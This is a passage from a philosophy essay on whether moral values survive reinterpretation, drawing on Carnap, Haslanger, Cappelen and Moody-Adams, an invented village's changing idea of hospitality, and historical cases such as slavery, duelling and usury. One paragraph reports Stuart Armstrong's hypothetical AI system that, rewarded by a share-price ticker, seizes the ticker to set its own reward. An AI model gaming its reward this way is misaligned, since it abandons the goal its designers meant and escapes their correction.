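- **Similarity.** People can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one. When one thing feels warmer than another, it usually has a higher temperature.
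- **Exactness.** The new concept has explicit rules of use. For temperature, thermometers supply them.
- **Fruitfulness.** The new concept helps people to state general truths, such as the laws that relate a gas's temperature to its pressure.
- **Simplicity.** The rules and the laws are as simple as the other criteria allow.

Carnap's four criteria for a good replacement concept are all matters of degree, and he allowed the new concept to differ considerably from the old. For example, biologists stopped counting whales as fish, although people had done so without hesitation. According to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, he thought no replacement was uniquely correct. One vague concept can have several exact successors for different purposes.

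Carnap's criteria are too permissive for anyone who wants to keep a value, because only similarity protects the old concept, and most readers think he ranked fruitfulness above it. Pinder also argues that fruitfulness should depend on what people want the new concept to do, since much useful inquiry produces no laws. Astronomers, for example, redefined "planet" to get a principled classification of objects like Pluto. By Pinder's measure, the innkeeper's definition is very fruitful, because it serves his purpose of filling rooms.

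### Strawson's objection

In 1963, the philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that exact scientific concepts don't solve philosophical problems about everyday ones. He compared Carnap's method to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Pinder thinks people usually quote this remark without the argument behind it. Strawson had in mind arguments in which every step looks sound but the conclusion looks unacceptable. For example, a plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there seems to be no reason to say that only one of them is wrong, so the plate is apparently neither. If we talk about temperature instead, the puzzle disappears, because at least one of them is mistaken about the plate's temperature. But we still don't know which step about warmth was wrong, or why it seemed right.

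Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, which serves many purposes crudely. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome, and nobody accuses him of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. The philosopher Patrick Maher answered that this is because the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife.

Moral problems can be of either kind. If the villagers want to know whom to house first on a crowded night, dependence may be more useful, whatever hospitality used to mean. But suppose a householder sends the merchant to the inn and is ashamed all evening. The new definition implies that the merchant's claim was weak. The householder can't learn from it whether his shame is a leftover habit or a response to something the definition missed, such as the many meals he had eaten at the merchant's table.

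Pinder points out that this objection applies only when people stop using the old concept. If they keep both, they can compare them and use results about one as evidence about the other. For some years after adopting the new definition, the villagers could therefore keep asking what a good host would do, and look closely at cases where the old and new concepts give different answers.

### Function and history

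Haslanger (2020) argues in *How Not to Change the Subject* that a concept can survive a change in what it applies to. She takes the content of a concept to be all the actual and possible things that fall under it, so the content of "dog" is every possible dog. Having the concept means being able to recognise such things, think about them and coordinate with other people about them. A vet and a child can therefore share the concept even though the vet knows far more about dogs.

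On this view, people can improve a concept in two ways. They can understand the same content better, as when they discover that poverty takes different forms in old and young people. They can also change the content, though critics object that a concept with different content is a different concept. Haslanger replies with the example of the metre. People have defined its length at least six times since 1798, sometimes altering it very slightly, and it seems reasonable to say that they corrected one concept rather than inventing a new one each time. She admits that this is an easy case, because people created the metre deliberately and for a known purpose.

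Haslanger's harder example is marriage. In the West, people long took it to be a union of one man and one woman, and it organised sexual intimacy, the care of children and household finances. She says that if the concept comes to include same-sex couples, it can remain the same concept because the wider set of couples has the place in the social system that the narrower set used to have.

But a thing has a function only relative to a system, and by Haslanger's account we choose which system to look at. The function of bees is to pollinate plants in one kind of farming and to produce honey in another. Marriage also helped keep women in low-paid work. Haslanger cites research on the United States between 1870 and 1922, when white working women expected to leave their jobs once they married and so had little reason to acquire skills. A feminist reformer wants marriage to keep supporting intimacy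 but stop keeping women in low-paid work. If she says its function has stayed the same, she means the functions she thinks worth keeping. This wouldn't trouble Haslanger, since she denies that any algorithm can decide such cases.

In *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control*, Cappelen rejects the view that a concept must keep its function for people to stay on the same topic. He argues that people sometimes revise a concept because they want it to do something else, and that the function of "family" can change a little while everyone still talks about families. He thinks a topic lasts through a history of connected use, much as a society can last even if none of its parts is there throughout. Whether two people are discussing the same topic also depends partly on how their conversation goes and on the interests of whoever interprets them.

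In *Changing the Subject*, Sundell (2020) objects that this captures only our ordinary judgements about who is discussing what. If an earlier and a later speaker apply "family" to different groups, one can say that families have some feature, the other can say that they lack it, and both can be right, so it is unclear what they disagree about. Cappelen replies that such disagreements affect how people live, and that people have fought wars over them without caring about the technical content of their words.

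Cappelen may be right about topics, but we can't use his account to determine whether a value has survived. The innkeeper and his critics are clearly discussing the same topic, and an unbroken series of village meetings connects the innkeeper's definition to the old custom. Yet if he wins the argument, a stranger's need no longer counts as a reason to open the door. The villagers can share the topic of hospitality and argue about it even if none of them still values it.

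Cappelen also thinks nobody can control what a word means, because its meaning depends on its history and billions of uses. This lack of control matters less for values. The villagers can't decide what "hospitality" means in the wider language, but they have some say in what they accept as a reason for giving someone a bed.

Some reformers need the old and new concepts to share more than a topic. *Sameness of Subject Matter in Conceptual Amelioration* (2025) argues that certain improvements to concepts require the subject matter itself to stay the same. When reformers insisted that a husband who forces his wife to have sex commits rape, they meant that such husbands had always been committing rape, not that the word would apply more broadly from then on. Similarly, villagers who say that turning refugees away was wrong even before the redefinition must hold that the old value already covered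 refugees, whatever its wording.

### Does moral progress need new concepts?

In *The Idea of Moral Progress*, Moody-Adams (1999) argues that moral progress depends on people gaining a deeper grasp of moral concepts they already have, such as justice and compassion. They see more of what a concept covers and find an account of it that better fits the experiences it is meant to describe. She thinks people couldn't take in a wholly new moral concept, because it would have no connection to anything they already understood. As the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2019) explains, she also thinks that progress is always local. A society can become more equal by some conception of equality, but we can't say that it has become better overall.

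Lewis similarly required an advance to appeal to people who accept the old maxim. Moody-Adams's version is easier to defend because she doesn't infer that people must accept all of traditional morality.

Recent critics accept that nobody could absorb a totally alien concept, but they think she overlooks new concepts that people can explain in familiar terms without reducing them to those terms. One of their examples is sexual harassment. From 1969, women in the United States met in groups to compare experiences that many had taken for private misfortunes. They found common patterns, and names such as "sexual harassment" and "sexism" let them discuss those patterns in public.

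Moody-Adams can reply that these women only deepened an existing concept, such as unjust domination. The critics give two answers, using the related concept of patriarchy. First, nobody could work out from a general idea of domination how patriarchy operates, for example through women's economic dependence or the roles families teach children. Second, the new concept can justify changing the old one. People who see that patriarchy can persist without physical violence have a reason to stop treating violence as essential to domination.

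The critics seem right about concepts, but people can gain a new concept without gaining a new value. The women in these groups presumably minded being humiliated and coerced at work before they had a name for it. The name helped them see what was happening, explain why it was wrong and get other people to take it seriously. The value could have stayed the same throughout.

People can also apply a concept better without changing it. During the Second World War, some villagers suggested throwing a small Jewish girl, Renée Lindenberg, down a well. A woman said that Renée was not a dog after all, and the girl lived. The villagers could probably see that she was a human being without a new idea of what a human being is. Their values already covered her, so this isn't an extension in the sense that matters for reinterpretation.

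### Four tests and a hostel

McPherson and Plunkett (2024) distinguish what continuity consists in from how to tell whether it has been lost. Four tests are natural candidates for telling whether a value has survived, and an invented case shows how their results can conflict.

Suppose the village builds a tax-funded hostel and stops lodging anyone at home. The warden takes in only people who have nowhere else to go. The villagers still condemn a warden who leaves a pedlar in the snow. But they pay the tax because frozen bodies on the road would frighten off the cheese buyers, and they would close the hostel if the buyers found another route.

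| Test | Has hospitality survived in the hostel village? |
|---|---|
| People keep most of the old verdicts | Yes: only the merchant's changes |
| The value has the same function | Yes, if its function was to keep travellers alive; no, if it was to make friends in other valleys |
| People have the same reasons for caring | No: they now shelter travellers to protect their trade |
| Earlier holders would accept the change once informed | Perhaps, until they learn why the villagers pay |

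The share of verdicts kept depends on how we count them. The hostel preserves three of the four kinds of verdict, but if forty of the last fifty guests were merchants, it preserves only ten of the fifty individual verdicts. More seriously, people can reach the same verdicts from different values, as the hostel villagers do. They can also reverse their verdicts for the sake of the same value. If hospitable villagers learnt that fumes from their stoves were killing guests, they would stop taking guests in, out of concern for them.

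Asking the earlier holders has a different weakness. If the founders detested foreigners, they might reject the extension to refugees however well it fitted their reasons for helping pedlars. They might also welcome the new school, even though learning is a different value from hospitality. Their approval is therefore better evidence that they would see a change as an improvement than that the value has stayed the same. How we inform them also matters. If we argue with them long enough, they may adopt our values, and their acceptance would then show only that we had persuaded them.

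The reasons test comes closest to what "the same value" means, because a value is something people care about for its own sake. The hostel villagers no longer care about travellers for their own sake, so they have discarded hospitality even though they house more people than their grandparents did. The other three tests are useful mainly as evidence about reasons. People can be wrong about their own reasons, so it is better to look at what they do when circumstances change, for instance when the cheese buyers stop coming.

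The test has a serious difficulty because we can describe a reason more or less broadly, and a broader description more easily survives when the value is redefined. The founders may have helped the pedlar because he was a traveller, because he would have frozen, or because decent people help others.

### Can any change count as reinterpretation?

A critic can use this to argue that the distinction between reinterpreting and discarding is empty. The contract village seems to have discarded hospitality, but its defenders can say that hospitality was always a way of treating outsiders decently, and that contracts are a better way. If someone disputes this, they can describe the value more generally and say that the village has always tried to do what is right. On that description, no society with a morality ever discards a value.

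Some rule, however implausible, will fit any old set of moral verdicts and any new one. If the verdicts concern different cases, the rule can list them all. If they conflict about the same case, the rule can include a date. Under such a rule, a village would house a penniless woman before contracts came in and turn her away afterwards. A rule like this exists even for a village that exchanged kindness for cruelty, so its existence is no evidence that a value survived.

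We can also get the opposite result by describing the old value narrowly, as a concern for travellers who stay a night or two. On that description, the villagers who took in refugees dropped one value and acquired another. Whether a change preserves a value then seems to depend only on how we choose to describe the old value.

But a description can fit the old verdicts without explaining them. "Treat outsiders decently" doesn't explain why decency required a bed for the pedlar, and it would have fitted just as well if the village had given every pedlar a coin and sent him on his way. Dependence would have been the wrong dimension if the villagers had thought it outrageous to send the drunken neighbour home, or had cared little about the lost boy. The rule with the date predicts every verdict but doesn't explain any of them, because no villager cared about the date.

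We can also ask whether a particular consideration kept its weight through the change. The penniless woman's need lost its weight when the contracts came in, even if the village has kept some broader concern for outsiders. The village can therefore have both discarded hospitality and reinterpreted decency. By the same reasoning, the villagers who redefined hospitality may have discarded something too. If their founders honoured every guest for his own sake, rich or poor, the villagers gave up that value when they denied the merchant a bed.

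This answers the strongest form of the objection, but it doesn't draw a sharp line between an informative description and an empty one. "Help people in trouble" is vaguer than "protect people who depend on you" but less vague than "be decent". This is one reason historical cases can be hard to classify. For example, some people think the Christian ban on usury was reinterpreted, while others think it was abandoned.

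### Do we name the true value afterwards?

Even when several descriptions are informative, we may pick the one that suits us afterwards. Stuart Armstrong, the AI researcher who doubted that concepts always have an obvious extension, raised this worry in an online exchange about whether people keep their values as their picture of the world changes. He suggested that before reliable contraception, people valued having children and enjoying sex as a bundle. Contraception let them enjoy sex without having children. By our present values, this looks mostly like a continuation of what people wanted before. But some people still strongly disagree, and Armstrong thinks a survey taken beforehand would have produced very mixed answers. He concludes that we tend to look back at whatever we kept and call it our "true values".

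His other example is an imaginary AI system that runs a company and gets its reward from the share price on a ticker. While the system is weak, it can raise the price only by making the company more valuable. Once powerful enough, it can seize the ticker and set the number itself. Armstrong regards this as a correct extension of the goal the system was given. Its designers wanted a valuable company, but as long as the price and the company's value rose together, they could not tell from the system's behaviour which of the two goals it had.

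In the village, the travellers and the people with no other shelter were also the same people until the refugees came. The villagers then said that the point of hospitality was to take in people with no other shelter. They could have said just as coherently that it had always been to take in people on a journey.

The worry is greater if practices usually change before beliefs do. Moody-Adams is often read as saying that people first gain a moral insight and then act on it, but Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices* challenges that order. *The dynamics of moral progress* argues that beliefs and practices change together, mainly because the social, economic and epistemic conditions in which people make moral judgements change. If a village has already taken in refugees because it needs farmhands, whoever then redefines hospitality knows that the neighbours would like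 a definition that justifies what they did.

Armstrong's contraception example is less damaging than it first appears. The other participant in the exchange replied that the two desires probably grew out of different experiences, which suggests that they were never a single value. Many people who use contraception also want children for their own sake, so they have separated the two values and kept both. People who valued the connection itself, as some religious believers do, have lost something, and they are the ones who deny that the new value continues the old one.

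If earlier people would have given mixed answers, nobody can say in hindsight that the surviving part was the one true value all along. But reinterpretation doesn't require that claim, because it is a real change of value. People count as keeping the value if they still give the same weight to something they used to care about for its own sake. Armstrong grants that people preserve something of their earlier values as they adjust them.

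### What a claim of continuity must include

Someone who claims that a value has survived has to name the consideration that kept its weight if the claim is to be substantial. They also need evidence from before the change that this consideration explained the old verdicts, including refusals, better than its rivals did. For hospitality, good evidence would be a quarrel from the founders' time in which someone defended a guest who wasn't a traveller, perhaps the girl whose father had thrown her out. A story that villagers first told after the refugees had settled in would be much weaker evidence.

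People must also still be willing to make sacrifices for the consideration. The innkeeper says he values his guests' comfort, but he attends to it only when they pay, so their need alone never moves him. Villagers who have kept the value of hospitality will sometimes give up a bed for someone who has nothing to offer them, or at least regret that they can't.

Finally, people who claim to have kept a value after redefining it have to include what they dropped. Haslanger thinks we should acknowledge such changes and not pretend that we meant the new thing all along. The villagers who redefined hospitality can say that they kept their concern for people with no other recourse and stopped honouring guests as guests. Stated this way, their claim could turn out to be false, and the merchant can argue that they gave up the more valuable part.

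## What do past moral changes show?

We invented the reasons of the village's founders, but real people left letters, laws and records of their quarrels. Historians can use these to check whether a value survived a change, though they often disagree. Five well-known cases are the American struggle over slavery, the end of duelling in Britain, the decline of the ban on usury, the dissection of the poor in nineteenth-century England, and the sexual revolution. In most of them, people kept one value and discarded another at the same time.

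### Slavery and the Constitution

American abolitionists agreed that everyone has a right to liberty but disagreed about whether someone who believed this could stay loyal to the US Constitution. William Lloyd Garrison, who edited the Boston newspaper *The Liberator*, thought they could not. His *On the Constitution and the Union* (1832) described the Constitution as a bargain between free and slave states that was "null and void from the beginning", because nobody ever had the right to guarantee slavery. He also accused its framers of betraying their own Declaration of Independence, which says that all men are created equal. At a picnic outside Boston on 4 July 1854, he called the Constitution a covenant with death and burned a copy of it.

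Garrison's followers refused to vote or hold public office, and they called for an end to the Union under the slogan "No Union with Slaveholders". Finkelman (2000) explains in *The Covenant with Death and How It Was Made* that Garrison partly wanted to avoid the corruption of taking part in such a government. Henry C. Wright, a Garrisonian, said he would not vote even if his single vote would free every slave in the country.

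Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in 1838, began as one of Garrison's allies. Commonplace's *Slaveholders and Their Northern Abettors* quotes him as saying in 1849 that the framers' intent made the Constitution a pro-slavery instrument. Within a few years he had come to the opposite view. Thompson, in *Lecture on the Constitution of the United States*, defended Garrison's reading before a Glasgow audience in February 1860, and Douglass came to the city a month later to answer him. Douglass, in *The American Constitution and the Slave*, argued as follows:

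1. The Constitution is its text and nothing else. The framers met behind closed doors, and nobody published their debates for nearly thirty years, so the people who adopted the Constitution adopted only its words.
2. Those words never mention slaves or slavery.
3. When a law is ambiguous, judges must choose the innocent reading. Chief Justice John Marshall had ruled that lawmakers who mean to infringe rights must say so with "irresistible clearness".
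4. The preamble lists six purposes, which include justice and liberty but not slavery. It speaks of "we the people", and Black Americans are people.
5. American governments have therefore violated the Constitution by protecting slavery, and voters can end slavery by electing people who will obey it.

Thompson had relied on four clauses, and Douglass had a different reading of each.

| What the clause provides | Thompson's reading | Douglass's reading |
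|---|---|---|
| States count three-fifths of "all other persons" towards their seats in Congress | It gives slave states seats for people they enslave | It costs them seats that they would gain by freeing those people |
| Congress may not ban the "importation" of persons before 1808 | It protects the slave trade for twenty years | It promised to end the trade, and people then expected slavery to die with it |
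| States must hand over people who escape from "service or labour" | It returns fugitive slaves | It covers indentured servants and apprentices, since a slave cannot owe his master anything |
| The government may call out the militia to suppress insurrections | It commits the whole country to crushing slave revolts | It lets a president remove the cause of the revolts, which is slavery |

The Garrisonians and Douglass disagreed about the three-fifths clause because they compared it with different alternatives. A state with 500,000 slaves could count 300,000 of them. That is 300,000 more than if slaves didn't count at all, which was the Garrisonians' complaint, but 200,000 fewer than if the state freed them, which was Douglass's point.

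Douglass's reading of the fugitive clause is much harder to defend. Oakes, in *Frederick Douglass's Constitution*, points out that Douglass broke his own rule against appealing to the framers' debates, and then got them wrong. Douglass described fierce opposition and a committee ordered to reword the clause so that it would not apply to slaves. There was no such committee, and the two delegates Oakes quotes objected to making states capture fugitives or pay for their capture. Hardly anyone else in the antislavery movement thought the clause had nothing to do with slaves. If a claim of continuity has to explain the old verdicts, this one fails, because southern delegates asked for the clause to get their slaves back.

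But Douglass was mainly arguing about how to read the Constitution, rather than about its history. He told a story about a Rhode Island law that forbade Black people to go out after nine at night without a lantern. They carried lanterns with no candles in them, and a judge let them go because a law against natural liberty should be read as strictly as possible. The legislature then required a candle, so they carried unlit candles. Everybody in the story knows what the lawmakers want, but the judge enforces only what they wrote. Douglass proposed to treat the framers in the same way. He added that slaveholders also quoted the Bible in their favour, and that nobody responded by shouting "No Union with the Bible!" Instead, he said, people read it more closely and argued that it supported liberty.

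This is a good reason not to give up a text merely because others have misused it. It is a weaker reason to think the text was morally acceptable all along, since a reader who always picks the acceptable meaning can defend almost any document that is vague enough.

Douglass and Garrison both kept liberty and equality as values. Douglass also came to support the Constitution, restating what it required and applying its promises to the enslaved. Garrison rejected the Constitution and burned a copy of it, but he defended his decision by appealing to the Declaration of Independence and the gospel. He was therefore still drawing on inherited morality, as C. S. Lewis said every innovator must. The country as a whole eventually discarded the slaveholder's claim to own another person.

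Douglass had more influence than Garrison on what happened next. Oakes once believed Garrison had read the Constitution correctly, but now regards him as an outlier among abolitionists. Republican politicians shared Douglass's view that the Constitution did not recognise property in human beings and that the enslaved were persons with a right to due process. Barely a year after the Glasgow speech, Republicans were arguing that the government could use its war powers to free slaves. Several scholars trace the Fourteenth Amendment to the abolitionists' constitutional arguments.

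Garrison's reading has more support among historians. Finkelman himself calls the Constitution proslavery. Law & Liberty's *The Legend of the Proslavery Constitution* objects that historians take too much for granted about how the Garrisonians arrived at this reading after James Madison's notes on the framers' debates appeared in 1840. Events did not clearly prove either man right. Douglass later said that Americans could abolish slavery without altering a syllable of the Constitution, but they fought a civil war and then passed amendments that repealed the fugitive and three-fifths clauses. Yet the party that passed them had won power through the elections that Garrison told people to boycott.

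### Honour and the duel

In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah asks why British gentlemen gave up duelling in the mid-nineteenth century. They had known the arguments against it for generations. The churches condemned it, the law treated a killing in a duel as murder, and anyone could see that the better shot might be the man in the wrong. Yet in 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, challenged the Earl of Winchilsea to a duel for accusing him of plotting to bring in popery. Wellington fired and missed, and Winchilsea fired into the air and then apologised.

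Appiah thinks that concern for honour, which had once supported the duel, came to work against it. He understands honour as a right to respect, earned by living up to their group's shared code. An honourable person cares more about deserving respect than receiving it, and so values honour for its own sake. Under the old code, an insulted gentleman deserved respect only if he was ready to risk his life over the insult. The duel also marked his rank, because gentlemen fought only each other.

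By the 1830s this had begun to break down. Newspapers let the public follow the duels of prominent men and laugh at them, and tradesmen had started duelling too. Once shop assistants fought duels, duelling could no longer show that a man was a gentleman. The standard of gentlemanly conduct was also changing. In 1844 the British army's Articles of War declared that it suited honourable men to apologise for an insult and to accept an apology, and in 1852 the Catholic theologian John Henry Newman wrote that a gentleman is someone who never inflicts pain.

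British gentlemen thus still wanted to deserve their peers' respect, but they changed their minds about what earned it and dropped the duty to duel. It is less clear that they redefined honour in terms of an underlying quality. That quality may be self-command, since a man shows it both when he stands still to be shot at and when he ignores an insult. This would explain why gentlemen under the old code despised a man who lost his temper and brawled in the street, but not why they despised one who calmly declined a challenge.

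Duelling may have declined partly without any change in values. If a gentleman fought partly to show his rank, and duelling stopped showing it, he had a reason to stop even if his values stayed the same. He would be much like someone who loses interest in a yellow box on learning that it holds no chocolates.

Writers also disagree about how deep the change went. Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues report in *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions* that Appiah counts the end of duelling as a revolution because a large change happened in a short time. The philosopher Robert Baker classifies the American campaign against duelling as only a reform. McCullough's review of Baker's 2019 book, both titled *The Structure of Moral Revolutions*, explains that the reformers changed only the scope or interpretation of existing norms and left "no semantic tracks in our language". Both views are compatible with reinterpretation,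 but the historian Donna Andrew's account of the English critics of duelling fits it less well. She stresses middle-class opponents who rejected the code of honour altogether and wanted a Christian society in which everyone answered to the same law. To the extent that these opponents ended the duel, they did so by discarding the value that Appiah says gentlemen reinterpreted.

Klenk and colleagues find that writers on moral revolutions agree that rational argument alone never brings one about. The end of duelling fits this well, since people had argued against duels long before they began to ridicule them. It also suggests that honour is of limited use to reformers. People who want to deserve respect will follow whatever code their group shares, so a change in fashion could turn them towards a cruel practice as easily as away from one.

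### Usury

The medieval Church taught that usury was a serious sin, and defined it as any charge for a loan beyond the sum lent. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas gave the best-known argument for this view. Someone who lends a house can charge rent, because the tenant uses the house and then gives it back. But nobody can use wine without using it up, so a seller who charges for the wine and again for its use sells the same thing twice. Aquinas thought that money resembles wine, because people use it by spending it, and he concluded that a lender may ask only for the same amount back.

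The scholastics, the theologians and lawyers of the medieval universities, also held that a fair exchange leaves neither side worse off. If a lender lost something by making a loan, the borrower could owe compensation. They called this compensation *interesse*, the source of our word "interest". It didn't count as usury because it made up for a loss and was not a price for the loan. Over about four centuries, they and their successors recognised more and more grounds for claiming it.

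| Ground for compensation | Reason | Who could claim it |
|---|---|---|
| Late repayment | The borrower broke the agreement | Any lender whose contract set a date |
| Loss suffered | The lender had to borrow elsewhere, say, or leave a roof unrepaired | Lenders who could point to such a loss |
| Forgone gain | The lender would have earned a profit with the money | At first merchants, later anyone who could have invested it |
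| Risk | The borrower might never repay | Nearly every lender, where theologians accepted it |

The decisive ground for allowing interest was forgone gain. Aquinas rejected it, arguing that a lender can't sell a profit he doesn't yet have and might never make. Later theologians accepted it for merchants who took money out of their business to help someone. If a cloth merchant lends 100 ducats that would have earned him 8 over the year, he may ask for 108. His neighbour, who keeps 100 ducats in a chest, may ask only for 100. But if the city starts selling annuities that pay 5 ducats a year for every 100 invested, the neighbour also forgoes a gain by lending and may ask for 105. Once everybody with savings has somewhere to invest them, the exception covers almost every loan.

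Merchants could also combine contracts. An investor would put money into another man's business as a partner and pay that partner to insure his capital, both of which were lawful. He would then sell his uncertain share of the profits for a smaller fixed sum. This gave him a guaranteed return and no risk, as if he had lent at interest. The theologian Johann Eck defended this arrangement at a rate of 5% in a public debate in Bologna in 1515.

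The Catholic Church came to accept lending at interest without ever announcing that it had changed its mind. In 1745 Pope Benedict XIV repeated that nobody may profit from a loan as such, but added that lenders may have other grounds for asking for more than they lent. In the nineteenth century, Rome told confessors not to trouble people who lent at the legal rate. The Church kept the principle that a loan by itself gives no right to profit, and it kept its concern for fairness between lender and borrower. "Usury" had come to mean charging without a good ground, and in ordinary speech it now means charging too much. The Church no longer held that someone who lives by lending at interest is a sinner.

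Historians differ on whether the Church reinterpreted its ban on usury or abandoned it. John Noonan held in his standard 1957 history that the core of the teaching had survived, but he later used usury as a plain example of the Church changing its moral doctrine. Deuteronomy forbids taking interest from a brother but allows it from a foreigner. Benjamin Nelson argued that Christians first extended brotherhood to everyone, but eventually came to treat everyone equally as a foreigner who could be charged interest. Some economists suspect that the Church enforced the ban mainly where this kept its own borrowing cheap.

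The case of usury comes close to that of the innkeeper's "hospitality". Each exception to the ban followed from a principle the scholastics already accepted, and none by itself looked like giving up the ban. But a friar from 1200 who saw the result would have thought his successors had legalised usury while still using the word.

Allowing interest has a better defence than the one the scholastics mainly gave. In 1545 John Calvin rejected the argument that money is barren and allowed interest on loans to people who would profit from them, but not on loans to poor people in need. In effect, he judged loans by how far the lender takes advantage of someone who has no choice. This standard explains why people hated the village moneylender and why a loan to a shipping company is different. It also gives the ban a purpose after commerce has grown. The English Parliament abolished all legal limits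 on interest in 1854, and in 2015 British regulators capped the cost of payday loans, which suggests that concern about desperate borrowers lasted longer than the doctrine of usury.

### The bodies of the poor

Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists normally solve puzzles within a paradigm, a shared way of seeing their subject. When they find too many anomalies, results that the paradigm can't handle, a crisis follows, and they may adopt a new paradigm incompatible with the old one. Baker applies this model to morality and, as McCullough explains, distinguishes three kinds of moral change. In moral drift, outside forces change a community's morality without anyone intending it. In moral reform, dissidents change how people interpret or enforce their norms but keep the paradigm. In a moral revolution, dissidents try to replace the paradigm. They have to spread their ideas, get them into rules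 and laws, and win social acceptance, until people stop using the old moral vocabulary.

One of Baker's main cases is the dissection of the dead in England. Under the Murder Act of 1752, dissection was part of the punishment for murder, and most people were horrified by it. By the early nineteenth century, medical schools needed many more bodies than the gallows supplied, so they bought them from grave robbers. Baker treats this market as the anomaly. According to Nickel, he sees a society that forbade the desecration of corpses but paid grave robbers well to commit this crime because it also valued scientific medicine.

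The utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham and his follower Thomas Southwood Smith, a physician, argued that the dead could be useful to the living. Bentham asked in his will for his body to be dissected in public, and Southwood Smith carried out the dissection in June 1832. A few weeks later, Parliament passed the Anatomy Act, which ended the dissection of murderers and let the authorities hand over for dissection the unclaimed bodies of people who died in workhouses and hospitals. Baker concludes that opinion leaders had learnt to see the corpse in a new way and that the public followed. Borrowing Kuhn's phrase, he writes that afterwards it was "as if people were responding to a different world".

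Ruth Richardson's history, *Death, Dissection and the Destitute*, makes it doubtful that the public followed. The Anatomy Act took a procedure that people feared as a punishment for murder and in effect made it a punishment for poverty. Working families went on paying into burial clubs to save their dead from a pauper's funeral. Historians also disagree about the earlier Murder Act. Many have seen it as a step backwards, but Devereaux (2023), in *The Murder Act*, considers its effects humane because it confined dissection almost entirely to murderers, so London's surgeons dissected far fewer criminals. Brown (2022), in *Quiescent Bodies*, places the debates of the 1820s within a wider change in how surgeons handled emotion, which continued with the use of anaesthesia in the 1840s.

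The reformers seem to have still valued an intact burial for themselves but stopped giving it much weight for the friendless poor. If they had stopped caring about keeping the corpse intact, we would expect them to have offered their own bodies for dissection. Hardly anyone of Bentham's class did, which is why his will caused such a stir. The Act let people object to their own dissection or a relative's, and it required a decent burial afterwards. But someone who died alone in a workhouse often had nobody to object for them.

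Respect for the dead later returned in a clearer form. McCullough describes how doctors now routinely remove organs and tissue from the dead, provided they have appropriate consent and act respectfully. Respecting the dead has largely come to mean respecting what the dead person wanted and what the family can bear, which explains why the grave robbers' trade was an outrage and Bentham's dissection was not. People still care strongly about this value. In 1999, British parents learnt that Alder Hey hospital in Liverpool had kept their dead children's organs without telling them, and their anger led to a law that made consent the basis for using human tissue. Baker's single revolution doesn't capture this history well, because England first denied respect to one class of people and then reinterpreted it for everyone.

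Baker's model has also met objections in principle. In the 1970s two philosophers, Palmer and Schagrin, argued that morality has nothing like a scientific anomaly or a paradigm. *Understanding Robert Baker* draws on their objections and finds that Baker gives no measure of progress and says too little about how individual minds switch to a new way of seeing.

In *The Structure of Moral Revolutions*, an article with the same title as Baker's book, Pleasants (2018) defends the comparison with Kuhn but doubts that changes in individual minds explain much. He thinks the everyday moral practice of ordinary people is the equivalent of normal science, and that people do see things differently after a revolution. But they can seldom say when their view changed, just as he can't say when he lost his childhood prejudices. He therefore looks for the explanation mainly in the social structure around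 them.

Nickel replies that a change can matter even if nobody remembers it happening. An anthropologist who spent time in Jordan between 2009 and 2015 heard women puzzling over courtship, housekeeping and child-rearing as the country modernised. Such adjustments may be too ordinary to remember. This confusion can also explain why a society gets stuck or makes an arbitrary choice, which is hard to explain with an account that leaves out individuals.

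The Anatomy Act of 1832 gives some support to each side. The law and the workhouse made dissection routine without converting the people who feared it most, as Pleasants would expect. But Parliament might not have passed such a law if some legislators hadn't changed their minds first. Klenk and colleagues note that Baker requires a community "or its leaders" to accept the new paradigm. He can count the Act as a revolution only because he doesn't require the consent of the people whose bodies it concerned.

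### The pill and sexual morality

Nickel criticises a simple story of the sexual revolution, in which sexual freedom replaced chastity and fidelity. The contraceptive pill, which went on sale in 1960, let women have sex with little risk of pregnancy, and the churches were losing their authority.

Nickel argues that different groups began from different values and moved in different directions, which he calls differential change. His main example is Black Americans. Slaveholders had controlled whether and when their ancestors had children, and Black families had regained that control only recently and insecurely. The contraceptive pill became available to them alongside forced sterilisation, while others were stigmatising Black women for having children at all. A Black woman in 1965 could therefore reasonably wonder who wanted her to take the pill, even though a white student of the same age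 might see it as an escape from her parents' rules. Many evangelicals also changed their values, but without adopting sexual freedom.

Nickel calls moral change emergent when people have no old values to replace, as with early internet users. The idea also applies to the generation that grew up with the pill. A girl who turned sixteen in 1975 and never thought chastity important did not discard it as a value. Her society may have done so even though few of its members did. King's College London's *How Britain became socially liberal in just 30 years* compares a survey from 1989 with two from 2019 and attributes part of the shift in moral attitudes to baby boomers replacing a generation born before the Second World War. However, one of the 2019 surveys was online, and people may answer questions about sex more frankly online than to an interviewer.

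Nickel admits that the values Black Americans and evangelicals moved between are hard to label exactly. He presents his cases as plausible illustrations and says researchers still have to test his categories. He makes a good case that the simple story leaves people out, but doesn't show how many people followed each path.

The majority also kept more of the old sexual morality than the simple story suggests. Roughly nine in ten Americans still tell Gallup pollsters that it is morally wrong for married people to have an affair. The norm of fidelity has therefore survived, while the rule that sex belongs only in marriage has lost most of its force. Consent has become far more important, so people are now more lenient about sex between willing unmarried adults and stricter about husbands who force sex on their wives.

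One could call the change in sexual morality a reinterpretation of the old values, on the theory that they were always about protecting people from betrayal and abuse. That theory explains why people condemned adulterers and men who seduced girls with false promises of marriage, but not why they also condemned engaged couples who slept together and then married. The people who condemned those couples valued chastity for its own sake, which most of their grandchildren don't.

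Historians also disagree about how much the pill itself changed sexual morality. Hera Cook thinks reliable contraception was decisive in England, because fear of pregnancy had kept people to the old rules. Others point out that British clinics at first gave the pill mainly to married women, and that access widened in the late 1960s after influential people, including liberal clergymen, had become convinced that a sexual revolution was already under way. On their view, changing moral beliefs helped spread the pill as well as being influenced by it.

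### What five cases can establish

Five cases are enough to refute some general claims. People who reinterpret a value don't always defend the existing order, since Douglass used the Constitution against slavery and gentlemen used honour against the duel. Reinterpretation doesn't always protect a value either, as the history of usury shows. And people can want to discard an institution without rejecting the morality they grew up with, as Garrison did when he attacked the Constitution in the name of the Declaration.

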